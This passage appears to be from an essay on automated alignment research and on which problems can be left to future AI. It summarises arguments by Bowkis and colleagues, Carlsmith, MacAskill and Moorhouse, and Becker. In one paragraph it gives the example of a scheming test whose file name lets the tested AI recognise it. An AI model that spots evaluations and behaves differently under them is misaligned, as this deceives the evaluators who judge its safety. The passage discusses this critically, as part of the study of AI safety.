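The hardest part of the plan is judging all the evidence together to decide whether the next AI is safe to use. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could go badly wrong even if every AI involved is honest.

One of their reasons is that pieces of evidence may share a hidden assumption. Suppose you think a new AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds in favor of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of danger falls below 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same doubtful theory of how AIs behave, they may be worth little more than one study, which leaves the chance of danger at about one in three. Copies of one AI are especially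 likely to produce evidence that shares an assumption, because they have the same training and blind spots.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards an AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will be errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI might put a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test", a name that lets the AI being tested recognize the test.

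Scientists can usually correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, and later experiments showed that they were wrong. But if people wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Carlsmith agrees that the philosophical side of alignment is the hardest to check, since people have a poor record of settling disputes by argument alone. He suggests practising on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach them. If they can, the same checking methods might work on safety questions. I find this persuasive as a research program, but string theorists can check the physicists' answers, and nobody can yet do that for a claim that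 a superintelligence is safe.

Even if the plan works, it takes time, so Carlsmith thinks people may still have to slow down AI development while they carry it out.

### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the argument that people should work only on AI safety. According to that argument, if superintelligence turns out to be unsafe, it will take over and our other preparations won't matter. If it is safe, it can solve our other problems.

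MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can be left to future AI. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand now will make a difference only until AI can search much faster. They also think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait, because the technology will probably arrive late and better AI will be available to help prepare for it.

Other problems will arrive before superintelligence can solve them. A politician or a company head could use moderately capable AI to seize power before any superintelligence exists, and might then control the superintelligence too. Some opportunities to act will also close before then. Governments are now settling the rules for autonomous weapons, and rules of this kind can last for decades. Changing them could be slow even with superintelligence, because treaties take years to negotiate and faster AI doesn't shorten officials'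 terms of office.

Agreements to share power are easiest to make while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a country values a share *s* of the world's future resources at √*s*, so that each extra slice matters less than the last. A guaranteed 20 per cent is worth about 0.45 to it, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The country should therefore gladly sign a deal that guarantees its share before the race is over, but it would have no reason to sign after winning, because it would already have everything.

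Sometimes people can postpone the problem itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries agree not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now. That would leave time to decide, with AI's help, who may claim other star systems.

By these standards, climate change is a poor problem to leave to future AI. It is already doing harm, treaties are slow, and a coal plant built this year may run for 40 years. Abstract moral theory is a better one to leave, as long as nobody has to act on the answer soon.

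### Becker's charge that the promise is an excuse

The astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker thinks that talk of future AI helps people avoid present problems. In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an "ideology of technological salvation", whose followers believe that we need only "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". In a favorable review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) compares the believers to alchemists. The emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money searching for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to cure disease and make gold. The Academy of Sciences in Paris made a similar complaint about perpetual motion in 1775.

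Horgan, who also draws on Becker, applies the charge to Altman's remark about the climate. AI companies use huge amounts of energy and add to emissions now, and when asked about this, they promise that more AI will fix the problem.

Defenders can fairly answer that a claim may be true even if people use it as an excuse. Carlsmith considers two versions of this worry about his own plan. The first is that companies will cite automated safety research as cover for reckless development. He agrees this could happen, but thinks we should judge the plan on its merits and look for other ways to prevent the misuse. The second is that people will become complacent. He accepts this as a real concern, and replies that people still have a great deal of work to do and need a detailed plan for handing over the rest. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* similarly warns that early successes could make people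 careless just before the errors become serious.

Farrell concedes that grand visions may have been useful. He cites Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, and that this helped create modern capitalism. He suggests, though he isn't sure, that nobody would have paid for the first large AI models without equally strange hopes. But a hope that inspires good work may still be a poor basis for energy policy.

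Becker's charge is less convincing against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect an intelligence explosion but use it to argue for more work now on treaties, government and the rights of digital minds. It is more convincing against someone who promises that AI will solve climate change and then does nothing to bring that about. Investors have done little so far. Only 2 per cent of the money raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies that focus on AI, according to the IEA's analysts in RiEnergia.
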